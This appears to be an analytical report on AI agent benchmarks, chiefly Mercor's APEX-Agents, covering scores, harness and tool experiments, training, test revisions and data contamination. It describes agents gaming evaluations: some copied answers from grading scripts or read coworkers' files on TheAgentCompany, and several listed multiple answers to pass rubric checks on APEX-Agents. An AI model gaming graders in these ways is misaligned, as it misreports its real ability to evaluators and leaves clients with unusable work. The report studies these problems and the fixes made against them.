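Experts estimated the times for the two Mercor tests, and the APEX-Agents estimate is probably too high. APEX-Agents tasks are long only in their number of steps, which averaged between 19 (Opus 4.5) and 34 (GPT-5) for the four models in this comparison. A professional who knew the project could skip much of the searching in those steps.

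The time a task takes a human expert is also a poor predictor of how hard it is for models on APEX-Agents. Experts estimated 1.36 hours for the average banking task, 1.69 for consulting and 2.40 for law. Pass rates across all eight agents in the January results averaged 17.8% in banking, 12.3% in consulting and 17.1% in law. Agents passed law tasks at almost the same rate as banking tasks, even though the law tasks take 76% longer and have longer rubrics.

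Brand and Burnham point out that an agent on APEX-Agents or GDPval works from one static prompt and hands in one set of outputs, so Mercor did not move from single instructions to real collaboration either. Prompts on APEX-Agents can even be shorter than on APEX-v1. The request for Kenvue's price-to-earnings ratio, a deliberately brief example, is 33 words long. It is hard because of everything the agent has to look up.

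Outputs are also shorter on APEX-Agents. In 88% of its tasks, the agent only has to send a message. Opus 4.5 wrote the longest final answers of the eight agents, averaging 472 tokens, or about 350 words. GPT-5 averaged 307 tokens and Grok 4 only 166. GPT-4o, which wrote the shortest replies on version 1.0 of APEX-v1, still averaged 3,679 characters, or around 600 words. Of the three benchmarks, only GDPval regularly requires finished spreadsheets, slides and documents.

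The September revision didn't change this much. According to the dataset page for Mercor's *APEX-Agents 1.1*, 34 of the 240 tasks (14%) require a file, and the average rubric has 3.98 criteria.

A model that wrote long, well-organized replies on APEX-v1 could therefore score poorly on APEX-Agents even if it was still just as good at writing long documents. For example, it may have used the wrong spreadsheet and returned one wrong number.

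### Why GDPval scores can't be subtracted

GPT-5.2 matched or beat professionals in 70.9% of comparisons on GDPval and passed 23.0% of the tasks on APEX-Agents. The 47.9-point difference is about the same as the drop in GPT-5's score between the two Mercor tests, but it isn't meaningful, because GDPval's win-or-tie rate depends on how good the professional's work is, unlike the Pass@1 score on APEX-Agents.

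A simplified example shows how much this matters. Suppose that graders compared GPT-5.2's work on APEX-Agents with a professional's, and cared only about whether each output met every criterion. They would call it a tie if both passed or both failed. The model would lose only when the professional passed and it did not. If the model passes a share m of the tasks and the professional a share h, and their successes are independent, the model's win-or-tie rate is

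1 − h × (1 − m)

With m at 23%, the result depends almost entirely on the professional:

| Professional's pass rate | Model's win-or-tie rate |
|---|---|
| 100% | 23% |
| 60% | 54% |
| 38% | 71% |
| 23% | 82% |

A model that fails more than three-quarters of the tasks could thus match GPT-5.2's GDPval score if professionals passed only 38% of those tasks. Real graders would see differences between two failed outputs and call fewer ties, so 38% is not an estimate of how professionals would do.

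The grading standards also differ. The professionals who graded GDPval for Patwardhan and colleagues considered layout and style as well, whereas on APEX-Agents a response passes if its figures are all right and fails if even one is wrong, regardless of formatting. GDPval also draws its tasks from 44 occupations, compared with three for APEX-Agents.

Mercor could narrow this gap using the experts' work it already has from its baselining study. If other professionals compared that work with the agents' outputs without knowing which was which, APEX-Agents would have its own win-or-tie rate.

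## Experiments that change the instructions, the tools or the training

Keeping the tasks the same and changing one part of the setup is a more direct way to separate the causes of a low score.

### Shorter prompts and a longer one

GDPval prompts include a good deal of guidance on how to do the work. Patwardhan and colleagues tested how much this helps by cutting the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, removing details such as where to find particular data in the reference files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. Experts graded GPT-5's work on the shorter prompts, and its win rate fell. The model struggled most with working out the context.

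The paper's text doesn't give the size of the drop. The experiment also used an earlier version of the public tasks, so its win rates don't match GPT-5's main result of 39%. The experiment therefore shows only that shorter prompts lowered the win rate.

If a shortened prompt no longer says which tab holds the prices, the task is the same but takes more searching. If it no longer says that the client wants a one-page PDF, the model may be marked down for missing a requirement it was never given. The January version of APEX-Agents had both problems.

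Patwardhan and colleagues also tried adding instructions. They wrote a long general-purpose prompt that told GPT-5 to check its files before submitting them. The model had to

1. convert every page or slide to an image,
2. look at the images for text that was cut off, overlapping or hard to read,
3. run automatic checks for problems such as blank pages,
4. match each instruction in the request to the part of the output that dealt with it, and
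5. open the final files to make sure they worked.

GPT-5 could already view images, but it inspected its work this way only 15% of the time before the new prompt. Afterward, it did so 97% of the time. Black squares had appeared in more than half of its PDFs, and the new prompt eliminated them, probably by banning a special hyphen that some computers can't display. GPT-5's win rate rose by 5 percentage points.

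If the prompt raised the win rate from 39% to 44%, the expected time per task would fall from 360 minutes to 340 under the formula for time saved. That is a worthwhile saving, since OpenAI only had to write the prompt once.

The prompt was less successful with slides. Serious formatting errors fell from 86% of PowerPoint files to 64%, so most still had them even though GPT-5 was now looking at nearly all of its work. A failure to check therefore explains only some of its bad formatting.

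### Why Epoch AI suspected the tools

Brand and Burnham suspected that the tools in APEX-Agents made it understate what models could do. They counted 79 tools, more than the 63 that Mercor's paper gave for most worlds. Many were wrappers, which pass instructions to a well-known Python library, such as python-docx for Word files or python-pptx for PowerPoint.

A model was probably trained on a lot of code that uses those libraries, but it has to learn a wrapper's syntax from the description it is given. Managing so many tools also made the work more complicated. Brand and Burnham expected harnesses built around writing code, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, to get better results. This was a reasonable guess in February 2026, but they didn't test it.

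Mercor later found that its tools did cause failures. Before the training run it published in September, Mercor and the developers of the training software SkyRL looked for faults in the harness by reading an untrained model's attempts. Some Python packages were missing, so agents wasted turns finding out what they could use. The PDF reader jumbled the text of tables with several columns. The team fixed faults like these, cut off overlong tool results and let the model retry when it wrote a tool call incorrectly.

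These repairs and a few others raised the average score of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small open-weight model, from 22.7% to 28.7%. Mercor would have expected about the same gain from one full pass through the training tasks on the unrepaired harness. A stronger model might have gained less, since it could detect errors in a table and read the PDF another way.

### Five ways to use the same files

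*Is Bash All You Need?* provides a more systematic test. Its researchers, most of them at Microsoft, gave Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 all 480 APEX-Agents tasks under five conditions. Bash is a command line, or shell, in which an agent can run programs and write its own code. The conditions were

- **application tools only**, with 20 tools for documents, spreadsheets, mail and so on, but no way to run code,
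- **shell and tools**, with both available,
- **shell only**,
- **shell with saved scripts**, in which the agent could keep programs it had written and reuse them on later tasks, and
- **restricted programs**, in which the agent wrote Python code that could call the application tools but do nothing else.

The prompts differed only where a condition needed its own explanation, and each model kept its default reasoning setting. The results were:

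| Condition | Opus 4.8 pass rate | Cost per task | GPT-5.5 pass rate | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application tools only | 24.2% | $0.73 | 23.3% | $0.52 |
| Shell and tools | 29.8% | $0.60 | 29.6% | $0.42 |
| Shell only | 30.0% | $0.48 | 28.3% | $0.40 |
| Shell with saved scripts | 28.3% | $0.50 | 29.2% | $0.44 |
| Restricted programs | 22.3% | $0.61 | 20.6% | $0.48 |

Both models had pass rates five or six percentage points higher with only a shell than with only application tools, and at lower cost. For Opus 4.8, the cost per passed task (cost per task divided by pass rate) was $3.02 with application tools and $1.60 with the shell. The shell is cheaper partly because an agent can do several things in one step. The median number of tool calls was 7.5 with the shell and 13 with application tools.

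This does not confirm Brand and Burnham's suspicion, because the agents in Mercor's January test could already run code. They were closer to the shell-and-tools condition, where pass rates were about the same as with the shell alone. In a comparison of the same tasks for both models, adding application tools to the shell changed the mean score by −0.2 points, with a margin of error of about two points either way. The wrappers made the agents more expensive to run, but there is no sign that they made the work worse when the agents could also run code.

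The study tested only part of the suspicion. Its June version of the software had just 20 application tools, so it can't measure how much harm came from managing dozens of them.

The interface mattered least in law, where scores were similar under all five conditions. This fits the idea that code helps more with a valuation than with a legal memo.

Changing the interface also didn't change the main reasons for failure. The researchers had a language model assign a cause to each run that missed at least one criterion. In all five conditions, the main causes on APEX-Agents were omitted requirements, misapplied professional rules or definitions, and wrong numbers or formats. A total can still be wrong when a shell does the arithmetic, because the agent has to choose which column to add up.

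Comparing the two interfaces on only a few tasks could easily lead to the wrong conclusion about which is better. Scores differed between shell only and shell with tools on 318 of the 960 pairs of task and model, but the gains and losses almost cancelled out. Many of these differences are probably ordinary variation between runs.

The same researchers found a much larger effect on TheAgentCompany, a benchmark set in a simulated software company. Replacing application tools with a shell raised the mean score by 24.6 points. The researchers had built the application tools themselves, however, and agents might have scored higher with a different set.

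A shell also makes cheating easier. During development, some agents on TheAgentCompany copied answers from grading scripts on the web or read the simulated coworkers' files instead of contacting them. The researchers blocked both shortcuts before the final runs. The APEX-Agents rubrics and model answers are public, so anyone who gives an agent a shell with internet access would need to take a similar precaution.

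### From 5% to 25%

Training changes the model itself. In the usual form of reinforcement learning for agents, the model attempts the same task several times, a judge scores each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to repeat the choices it made in the higher-scoring attempts.

The largest reported gain on APEX-Agents came from a different method. In June, Mercor (2026) announced that it had worked with the startup Trajectory to raise GPT-OSS-120B's pass rate from 5% to 25%. The 5% matches the 4.7% the model scored in January.

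Trajectory used SDPO++, a version of self-distillation. Malde (2026), in *Scaling up Continual Learning*, a talk by the company's founder, explains the general approach:

1. The model attempts a task.
2. A copy of the same model receives a hint about the task and goes through that attempt, estimating at each point how likely every possible next token should be.
3. Training moves the original model, which has no hint, towards the copy's estimates.

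Reinforcement learning typically gives one score for a whole attempt, which Malde compares to getting an essay back marked 87 out of 100 with no comments. Self-distillation gives feedback on every token. But if the hint used in self-distillation contains the answer, the model may learn to skip the investigation it would need to do on a new task. In Malde's example of a user who can't log in, a hint that the login token has expired reveals the cause, while a hint to check the logs leaves the model to find it.

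Malde says a 120-billion-parameter model trained this way beat one trained by reinforcement learning on APEX-Agents tasks, but gives no scores. Neither the talk nor Mercor's announcement says whether Trajectory kept the 480 benchmark tasks out of the training, and a model trained on those tasks could have learned their answers.

The gain seems too large to come only from passing the same tasks more consistently. In January, GPT-OSS-120B passed 11.5% of the tasks at least once in eight attempts. To reach 25%, it had to pass many tasks that it had almost always failed. The model may have gained new skill, but memorizing answers would produce the same pattern.

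Without results on other tests, the jump from 5% to 25% is weak evidence of general improvement. *Denser ≠ Better*, a study of the related method SDPO, found that self-distillation can make a model specialize faster, but doesn't stop it from forgetting other abilities and can fail badly on unfamiliar kinds of tasks. Trajectory modified the method for long agent runs, so its model may not have these problems.

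### Training runs with separate tasks

Mercor's other training projects are better documented and used separate training tasks. Foody, Vidgen and Robinson (2026) describe one in *Expert data drives model performance*, a January run in which the company Applied Compute trained the open-weight model GLM-4.6 on 874 tasks from 50 worlds. None of those tasks or worlds appear in the benchmark. The model's Pass@1 score nearly doubled from 3.8%.

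In one example, the task was to decide whether a company's payments to its shareholders complied with US tax law. Before training, the model assumed that the payments matched each shareholder's stake and wrote a professional-looking memo with the wrong conclusion. After training, it spent nine steps reading the tax code, ran scripts to check the payments and found that the company had overpaid one shareholder. This is a single example chosen by Mercor, but OpenAI also told GPT-5 to check its work in the longer prompt.

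A second run used almost 2,000 tasks to train GLM-4.7, producing AC-Small. *Scaling Data leads to SOTA Legal Performance on APEX-Agents* (Foody, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) reports that AC-Small ran code in 98% of its attempts and took 43 steps on average, compared with 19% and 72 steps for the original model. The original model often got stuck repeating broken tool calls.

But this comparison changed the harness as well as the training. Mercor tested GLM-4.7 in the original ReAct harness and AC-Small in a simpler one. Foody and colleagues say that the original harness often improves performance, which would make the training look less effective than it was. The later harness repairs suggest that the difference in harnesses could also have made the training look more effective than it was.

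The September run gives the clearest evidence. Mercor trained Qwen3.5-397B-A17B on 1,928 tasks, again with no worlds or prompts from the benchmark, and its Pass@1 score rose from 16.1% to 27.3%. Mercor then tested the trained model in OpenCode, a harness with no application tools, where the agent works entirely through code and files. Most of the improvement remained, so the model had learned more than how to use one particular set of tools.

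### What such gains say about general skill

Training and testing on separate tasks rules out simple memorization, but both sets of tasks come from the same company, cover the same three professions and use the same kind of rubric. A model can learn that a task usually requires one exact figure, or that the relevant number tends to be in a spreadsheet, without getting better at banking.

Published results from Surge AI, another company that sells training data, show how large this effect can be. After training on simulated office work, its model gained 17.3 points on unseen tasks of the same kind but only 3.5 to 9.6 points on three outside benchmarks, although the gains aren't directly comparable because the tests differ in difficulty.

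Robinson (2026), in *Generalization results from training on the APEX-Agents dev set*, tested AC-Small on other benchmarks:

| Benchmark | GLM-4.7 | AC-Small |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval, win-or-tie rate | 55.0% | 62.7% |
| APEX-v1, mean score | 52.5% | 58.2% |
| Toolathlon, a test of tool use | 26.5% | 34.6% |

The GDPval result comes from a single run. Scores on HLE and GPQA, two exams of knowledge and reasoning, hardly changed. This suggests the model learned better working habits but few new facts.

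AC-Small's largest single-turn gains were in medicine and law, and it did slightly worse in finance, even though the training tasks included finance and no medicine. Robinson attributes the medical gains to better habits, such as keeping important details. In one diagnostic task, GLM-4.7 recommended a colonoscopy without mentioning biopsies, while AC-Small included such details.

Another possible reason is that AC-Small writes more. Its final answers on APEX-Agents were about three times as long as GLM-4.7's, partly because GLM-4.7 often gave a short reply saying it couldn't find the files. The medical rubrics in APEX-v1 reward extra detail, whether or not it reflects better medical judgment.

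Training on this kind of task can also change a model's rank. In September, Mercor reported that the trained version of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had overtaken Claude Opus 4.5 on APEX-Agents. Opus 4.5 hadn't gone through the same training on Mercor's tasks, so the result doesn't show that the smaller model was better at office work in general.

### How much of a low score belongs to the model

GPT-5's mean score was 34 points lower on APEX-Agents than on APEX-v1, and the experiments allow a rough estimate of how much of that gap was due to the tools. On APEX-Agents, changing the interface raised scores by at most 7.4 points, for Opus 4.8, and Mercor's repairs added about six points for a much weaker model. If better tools had raised GPT-5's score by seven points, about four-fifths of the gap would have remained. The real effect may have been smaller, because GPT-5 could already run code, or larger,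 because it had so many tools to manage.

There's no similar estimate for the instructions. When they leave out context that an agent needs, the lost points are due to the model if the agent overlooked that context in the files, and due to the task if the files don't contain it either.

The models' own weaknesses probably explain most of the low score. Even with their best interfaces, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 failed about 70% of the tasks, though both might have done better with more reasoning. But training can reduce these weaknesses. One model's pass rate rose by 11 points after it was trained on fewer than 2,000 tasks.

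## How scores rose during 2026, and what unseen tasks show

The best Pass@1 score on APEX-Agents rose from 24.0% in January 2026 to 84.2% in November. Models improved a great deal, but Mercor also revised the test in September, so scores from before and after the revision aren't directly comparable.

### Top scores on two versions of the test

| Date in 2026 | Leading model | Pass@1 | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
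| January | Gemini 3 Flash | 24.0% | Original, 480 tasks |
| By April | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.5% | Original |
| Before July | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.6% | Original |
| September | Claude Fable 5.1 | 68.6% | 1.1, 240 tasks |
| Autumn | Gemini 4 Argon | 82.4% | 1.1 |
| November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 84.2% | 1.1 |

About 26 points of the 60-point rise came on the original version and about 16 on version 1.1. The other 19 points are the gap between scores on the two versions, which combines the effects of better models and a changed test.

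The figure for Gemini 3.1 Pro is the least reliable in the table because it comes second-hand from LLM Stats, a site that compiles scores. The next figure, for Gemini 3.5 Flash, is more reliable. Mercor's *Gemini 3.5 Flash tops all APEX-Agents leaderboards* gives 49.6%, and the model scored 47.1% in Artificial Analysis' *APEX-Agents-AA Benchmark*, a separate implementation of the test. The order of posts in Mercor's *Model releases* places the 49.6% result before the launch of GPT-5.6 in July.

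Artificial Analysis's highest score is 59.1%, for Qwen4 Max. Its top three include none of the models that lead Mercor's current leaderboard, so they provide no independent check on Mercor's scores above 60%.

The last two rows are only weeks apart. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) describes Neon, released by November 18, as Google's fourth model in seven weeks. Neon has the best consulting score on Mercor's leaderboard, 95.3%, but it isn't among the top three in banking, where the third-best score is 80.9%. Its overall score is therefore at most about 83.4%, just below Carbon's.

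The recent figures are Pass@1 scores, although Mercor calls mean score the main ranking metric on its leaderboard page. They would be much less impressive as mean scores. The axis of the chart in Mercor's newsletter is labeled Pass@1, and the chart shows Argon at 82.4%, the same figure that appears beside Carbon's 84.2% on the benchmarks page.

The scores for each job also look like pass rates. With 80 tasks per job and four runs per task, every pass rate would be a multiple of 1/320. Carbon's 86.9% in banking, for example, matches 278 passes out of 320. Eight of the nine job scores on the leaderboard page fit this pattern, whereas only about a third of random one-decimal figures would. Mercor's methodology page lists three runs per task, but these scores suggest four.

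### How several answers can beat one

The Kenvue task, with the invented numbers used earlier, shows how scattergunning works:

1. The agent has to report one price-to-earnings ratio. It finds two share prices and two earnings figures, and doesn't work out which ones the request means.
2. It reports 29.47 using diluted earnings, 29.09 using basic earnings and 22.63 using the market price.
3. The judge model checks whether the answer gives the ratio as 29.47.
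4. The answer does, so it meets the criterion. No other criterion takes points away for the two wrong ratios.

An agent that picked one of the three at random would be right a third of the time, while one that listed all three would always pass. Listing every answer helps more when a task involves several choices. Two independent choices with two options each give four possible answers, so a random guess would pass 25% of the time and a full list would still always pass.

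The list is much less useful to the client, because someone still has to decide which ratio is correct, and that decision was most of the task.

If the files don't show which of two earnings figures the team uses and the agent can't ask, the most honest reply may be to give an answer for each. Bennett and colleagues accept that such replies are arguably correct when information is missing, but add that a banker would normally choose one set of assumptions for a buyout model. The original tasks sometimes lacked necessary information, so some of the hedging on them was probably justified.

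Mercor discovered in early July that models were raising their APEX-Agents scores by hedging their answers, although it had described the same weakness in APEX-v1 the year before. While it revised the test, it removed or withheld the scores of models that hedged. Gemini 3.5 Flash's score of 49.6% dates from before the discovery and may include some credit for hedged answers.

Training could encourage the habit. If the training rubrics check only whether the right answer appears, a model gets a higher reward for listing several candidates than for choosing a single wrong one.

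### A stricter judge

Mercor responded by auditing the tasks three times, using a new judge model and giving the agents explicit instructions. In the first two audits, experts checked that each task had a single correct answer that an agent could find. In the third, they checked that the information added to settle unclear points was fairly placed.

The new judge is DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731. If an agent gives several answers to a criterion in the hope that one is right, the judge gives no credit for that criterion, but the agent can still earn credit for the others.

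To teach the judge the difference, Mercor's researchers hand-labelled 1,407 criteria from 337 runs. They refined the judge's prompt with GEPA, an automatic method that works by trial and error, and tested the result on 354 of the labelled criteria, which they had set aside.

The new judge detected scattergunning far more often than a judge with no special instructions, and was more accurate than the average of three independent human graders. But its false negative rate, the share of met criteria it wrongly rejects, was 8.0%, compared with 5.3% for the judge without them. The test set had only 354 criteria, so the difference amounts to fewer than ten extra mistakes, and neither rate is very precise.

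Consulting tasks have 4.34 criteria on average, so if the judge made such errors at random on ordinary work, a perfect answer would pass only about 70% of the time (0.92^4.34). Neon scored 95.3% in consulting, so the judge must be more reliable than this on the best models' answers. Mercor's labelled sample probably contained many borderline cases.

Those cases can be hard for people to judge too. An agent might write "29.47 (29.09 on basic earnings)", where the second figure could be a helpful note or a hedge. The new judge will sometimes mark down a careful answer, which Mercor considers acceptable in order to catch more hedging.

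The agents' instructions define scattergunning and include a warning that it earns zero. Some older models did it anyway, and Bennett and colleagues put their penalties at "over 20% on Pass@1" compared with the simpler judge. It is unclear whether this means percentage points or a share of the score. Most newer models had no penalty, and a few had a small one. This comparison is the best available measure of how much hedging raised scores, because both judges graded the same tasks.

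### What else changed in version 1.1

Version 1.1 has 80 tasks for each job, half as many as before. According to Mercor's dataset page, the tasks are set in 31 worlds containing 5,182 files. This version omits two of the original ten banking worlds.

Mercor added missing information to the world for tasks that had been vague. A team's preferred way of calculating a figure might now be in an email, a spreadsheet or a project document. Mercor left most of these details out of the request because a manager wouldn't normally spell them out, but the standing instructions tell agents that relevant context may be in the files and messages.

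The new harness is a simpler loop than the January one. Mercor also checked 26,302 earlier runs for software packages that agents had tried to use, and installed every package that appeared at least 25 times. This should reduce failures caused by missing software, although Mercor gives no separate figure for its effect.

Anyone repeating the results has to be careful with the settings. The dataset page lists a default limit of 250 steps, but on its page about Harbor, the platform for running the test, Mercor gives a limit of 100 and says this matches the leaderboard runs. The leaderboard run of Claude Opus 5.5 also used the maximum reasoning effort. With the default settings, Claude models run without extended reasoning, so an outsider could easily get a lower score from the same model.

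### Who read the mail

In January, the ten tools that agents used most included no mail or chat tools. In version 1.1, looking through messages became one of the main differences between models.

Gemini models searched messages most often, with Gemini 3.8 Flash doing so in 93.1% of its runs. Claude models searched them slightly less often but generally made better use of what they found. Bennett and colleagues report a 24.3% task-level gain in Pass@1 for Claude Fable 5.1.

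Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol searched in only about 15% of runs, despite the hint in their instructions. Kimi K3 gained the most of any model when it searched, at 29.7%. If that figure is in percentage points and would also apply to the other 85% of runs, searching every time would raise its score by about 25 points.

The real gain would probably be smaller. Kimi K3 may have searched mainly when it noticed that something was unclear, which is when a search helps most. The agent may also be more careful in other ways in runs where it checks the mail. Still, the result suggests that a model can fail many tasks because it doesn't look for information it could have used well. This supports part of Mercor's original explanation for the low scores in January.

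The same model sometimes found and sorted out the relevant messages in one run but never looked for them in the next. This helps explain why the gap between Pass@4 and Pass^4 was larger in version 1.1 than in the original.

GPT-6 Astra was the most consistent model in September, with a Pass^4 of 56.3%, meaning it passed about 135 of the 240 tasks in all four runs. This is far better than in January, when Pass^4 could not have been above 24%, because it can never exceed Pass@1. But Astra still failed at least once on the other 105 tasks, nearly half of the total.

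Carbon's Pass@1 is 84.2%, so its Pass^4 could be anywhere from 37%, if its failures are spread over many tasks, to 84%, if they are concentrated in a few.

### From worst job to best

The results by job suggest that the revision itself had a large effect. In January, the eight agents' average score was lowest in consulting. In November, the best score was highest in consulting, at 95.3%, compared with 86.9% in banking and 76.7% in law.

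Consulting went from the hardest job to the easiest, which better models alone don't easily explain. The original consulting tasks may have been unusually vague and so gained most from the audits. A consultant often has to choose which markets to include or which year to start from, and if the rubric has one exact answer, other sensible choices are marked wrong. Mercor may also have happened to keep the easier consulting tasks. Newer models could also have become better at consulting, but they would have had to improve much faster there than in law.

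With a top score of 95.3%, the consulting part has little room left to distinguish future models.

### The old gap closes

In late 2025 and January 2026, GPT-5 had a mean score of 67.0% on APEX-v1 and a Pass@1 of 18.3% on APEX-Agents. Three models appear near the top of both of Mercor's current leaderboards, and none of them shows a gap like that:

| Model | APEX-1, mean score | APEX-Agents 1.1, Pass@1 | Difference |
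|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 81.1% | 82.4% | +1.3 points |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 80.0% | 84.2% | +4.2 points |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 76.9% | 78.0% | +1.1 points |

All three score higher on APEX-Agents than on APEX-1, even though APEX-Agents uses Pass@1, the stricter metric. The differences are small enough to be due to chance, since the margins of error are more than four points on APEX-Agents and about two on APEX-1. If both tests used the mean score, the differences would be larger.

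The comparison can't show that agentic work is now easier for models than answering a single prompt, because the two tests use different tasks and Mercor's three audits removed unclear tasks from APEX-Agents but not from APEX-1. If APEX-1 still has criteria like the one about a scarce immune cell, which a good doctor might not mention, even an excellent reply will lose points, and 81% could be close to the practical maximum.

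Agents can also run code, so having to open a spreadsheet with the right tools might now help rather than hinder them on a task like the TPG buyout.

Another reason for caution is that models can be trained on similar tasks. Mercor's *Off-the-shelf data* offers AI companies 2,620 training tasks in the style of APEX-Agents. Of these, 1,950 are in finance, consulting and law, about eight times as many as in the benchmark. The gains from this training may not carry over fully to a company with different files and habits.

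Other legal work is still much harder for the same models. Argon passes 76.7% of the law tasks on APEX-Agents but only 27.4% of those on Harvey LAB, a set of 1,749 legal tasks from the AI company Harvey. Harvey LAB grades finished memos, contracts and court filings, whereas most law tasks on APEX-Agents need only a short message. Argon's high score is therefore specific to the kind of output that APEX-Agents requires.

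### Public tasks and private ones

Mercor has published every task in version 1.1 and a reference answer for each. Its terms forbid training on them, but it can't easily check whether anyone has. Without web search during the test, agents could only have seen the answers in training.

There is no evidence that any particular company trained on the answers, but APEX-Agents has no private tasks that could be used to check. The APEX-1 leaderboard does use private cases.

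GDPval Extended gives a rough idea of how much this might matter. Mercor added 132 new private tasks to the 213 public ones in its own version of GDPval, which reports mean scores instead of win-or-tie rates. These are the five models with the best scores on the private tasks:

| Model | Public tasks | Private tasks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 85.9% | 76.4% | 9.5 points |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 88.3% | 75.8% | 12.5 points |
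| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 86.5% | 70.9% | 15.6 points |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 87.0% | 70.0% | 17.0 points |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.6% | 68.7% | 17.9 points |

The public tasks now barely separate the leading models. The five models score within 2.4 points of each other on them, compared with a spread of almost eight points on the private tasks.

Comparison with an earlier list from Mercor shows the same pattern over time, with most of the progress visible only on the private tasks. The best public score on the earlier list was 86.0%, for Grok 4.6, and the best private score was 65.3%, for Claude Fable 5. The top public score has since risen by only about two points and the top private score by 11. On the earlier list, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 85.2% on the public tasks, almost the same as Argon does now, but its 57.8% on the private tasks was nearly 19 points below Argon's current score.

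### Familiar tasks or harder ones

One explanation for the gap is that the public tasks have been available since 2025, so they may have been in models' training data, or developers may have tuned their models on them. The other is that Mercor's new tasks are harder. Mercor has a reason to write hard tasks, since a test that models already pass is of little use to its customers.

When Mercor extends another benchmark, its private questions can differ a lot in difficulty from the public ones. HLE is a public exam of very hard academic questions. Claude Opus 5 scores 52.0% on the public questions and 61.0% on Mercor's private ones, and GPT-5.6 Terra scores 44.9% and 70.7%. Familiarity can't explain a higher score on unseen questions, so Mercor's additions to HLE must be easier for these models. Its additions to GDPval could equally be harder.

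The extended version of SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix faults in real software, points the other way:

| Model | Public tasks | Private tasks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.9% | 78.7% | 17.2 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | 93.5% | 82.0% | 11.5 points |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 82.9% | 82.7% | 0.2 points |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 77.8% | 78.7% | −0.9 points |

Fable 5 is 18 points ahead of GPT-5.6 Terra on the public tasks, but the two have the same score on the private tasks. Greater difficulty alone doesn't seem to explain this, because private tasks that were harder for everyone should lower all four models' scores. Fable 5's training data may have included more of the public tasks or very similar ones. Fable 5 could also be better at the kinds of fault in SWE-bench, which come from only 12 software projects. With only 50 private tasks, the equal scores could also be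 partly luck.

Both explanations are probably partly right for GDPval Extended. Every listed model does worse on the private tasks, as expected if those tasks are harder. The gaps also vary widely, from 9.5 points for Argon to 27.4 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. This could be because some models are more familiar with the public tasks than others, or because the public tasks are too easy, since strong and weak models score similarly on easy tasks and differ more on hard ones.

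Several experiments could separate the two:

- **Test an older model.** Claude Opus 4.1 came out before OpenAI published the GDPval tasks, so any gap between its public and private scores would reflect difficulty. If it lost 8 points on the private tasks and a newer model lost 17, familiarity would be a likely cause of the difference.
- **Ask professionals to do both sets.** If they did equally well on each, the private tasks would not be harder in general, although they might still be harder for models.
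- **Change the public tasks.** Someone could alter the figures in the source files so that the correct answer changes. A model that had memorized the old answer would then get the task wrong, while one that did the work would not.
- **Use tasks from the same source.** OpenAI has kept 1,100 GDPval tasks private. The same process produced them and the 220 public ones, so a large gap between them on new models would be strong evidence of familiarity.

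The comparison with OpenAI's private tasks would be the most convincing, but it would be imperfect because the public tasks take professionals slightly longer on average. OpenAI could run it fairly cheaply with a judge model.

Changing the files would suit APEX-Agents best because many of its tasks end in a single number that depends on a few inputs. Mercor could, for example, change one growth rate in a valuation model and calculate the new answer. It could then publish the original tasks and keep the altered ones private.

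Until someone does this, the size of any familiarity effect on APEX-Agents is a guess. If it were as large as the gaps in the table of GDPval scores, Carbon's 84.2% would correspond to between 66% and 75% on unseen tasks. That range is probably too low, since some of the GDPval gap likely comes from harder tasks, but even it would be about three times the best score in January.

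## Real freelance jobs and projects that last weeks

The average APEX-Agents task takes a professional less than two hours, and most require only a short message as output. Four other benchmarks have tasks that are closer to complete jobs. Agents also score low on these, but the length of the work is only one possible reason, and often not the most convincing.

| | Remote Labor Index | Agents' Last Exam | AA-Briefcase | Harvey LAB |
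|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Jobs freelancers had finished | Experts' past projects | Simulated business projects | Legal work set by attorneys |
| Size | 240 projects | 1,490 tasks | 91 tasks in 4 projects | 1,749 tasks |
| Human time | 28.9 hours on average | Hours to weeks | – | – |
| Grading | People compare the work with the freelancer's | Mostly fixed checks by software | Judge models | Rubric for finished documents |
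| Best first result | 2.5% | 24.0% | 3% | – |
| Best recent result | 15.8% | 45.9% | 1,811 Elo points | 27.4% |

### Jobs from the freelance market

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) comes from the Center for AI Safety, a research organization, and the data company Scale AI. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) hired 358 freelancers through the online marketplace Upwork and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. An agent receives a project's brief and input files, and its work has to match what the freelancer produced.

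The projects include architectural plans, product designs, animations, games and data analysis. They took the freelancers 28.9 hours on average, although half took 11.5 hours or less. The median price was $200.

Graders spend up to 20 minutes on each project. They judge whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work and whether it satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's does. Three people grade each project, and the majority decides. Mazeika and colleagues had tried detailed rubrics but found that a design could meet every item and still look unprofessional.

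The graders agreed with each other 94.4% of the time. As on GDPval, though, agreement is easier when most of the work is weak. Two graders who each accepted 3% of the work at random would also agree 94% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as agents produce more complex work.

In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, matched the freelancers on six of the projects, or 2.5%. Those six were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%, so Manus succeeded mostly on cheaper jobs.

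By February 2026 the top score was about 4%. The latest results, in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, are much higher:

| Model | Projects matched |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |

The newsletter Import AI (2026) puts the new record at 16.1% and dates it to July. The difference might come from excluding the ten projects that the researchers have made public, since 38 out of 240 is 15.8% and 37 out of 230 is 16.1%.

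The scores rose partly because the models improved and partly because the Center for AI Safety improved the setup. Agents now get up to 24 hours per project and a desktop with more than 30 professional applications. A second agent reviews the work as a demanding client would and sends it back for changes. The budget is $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run. The models and the setup changed together, so the scores don't show how much each contributed.

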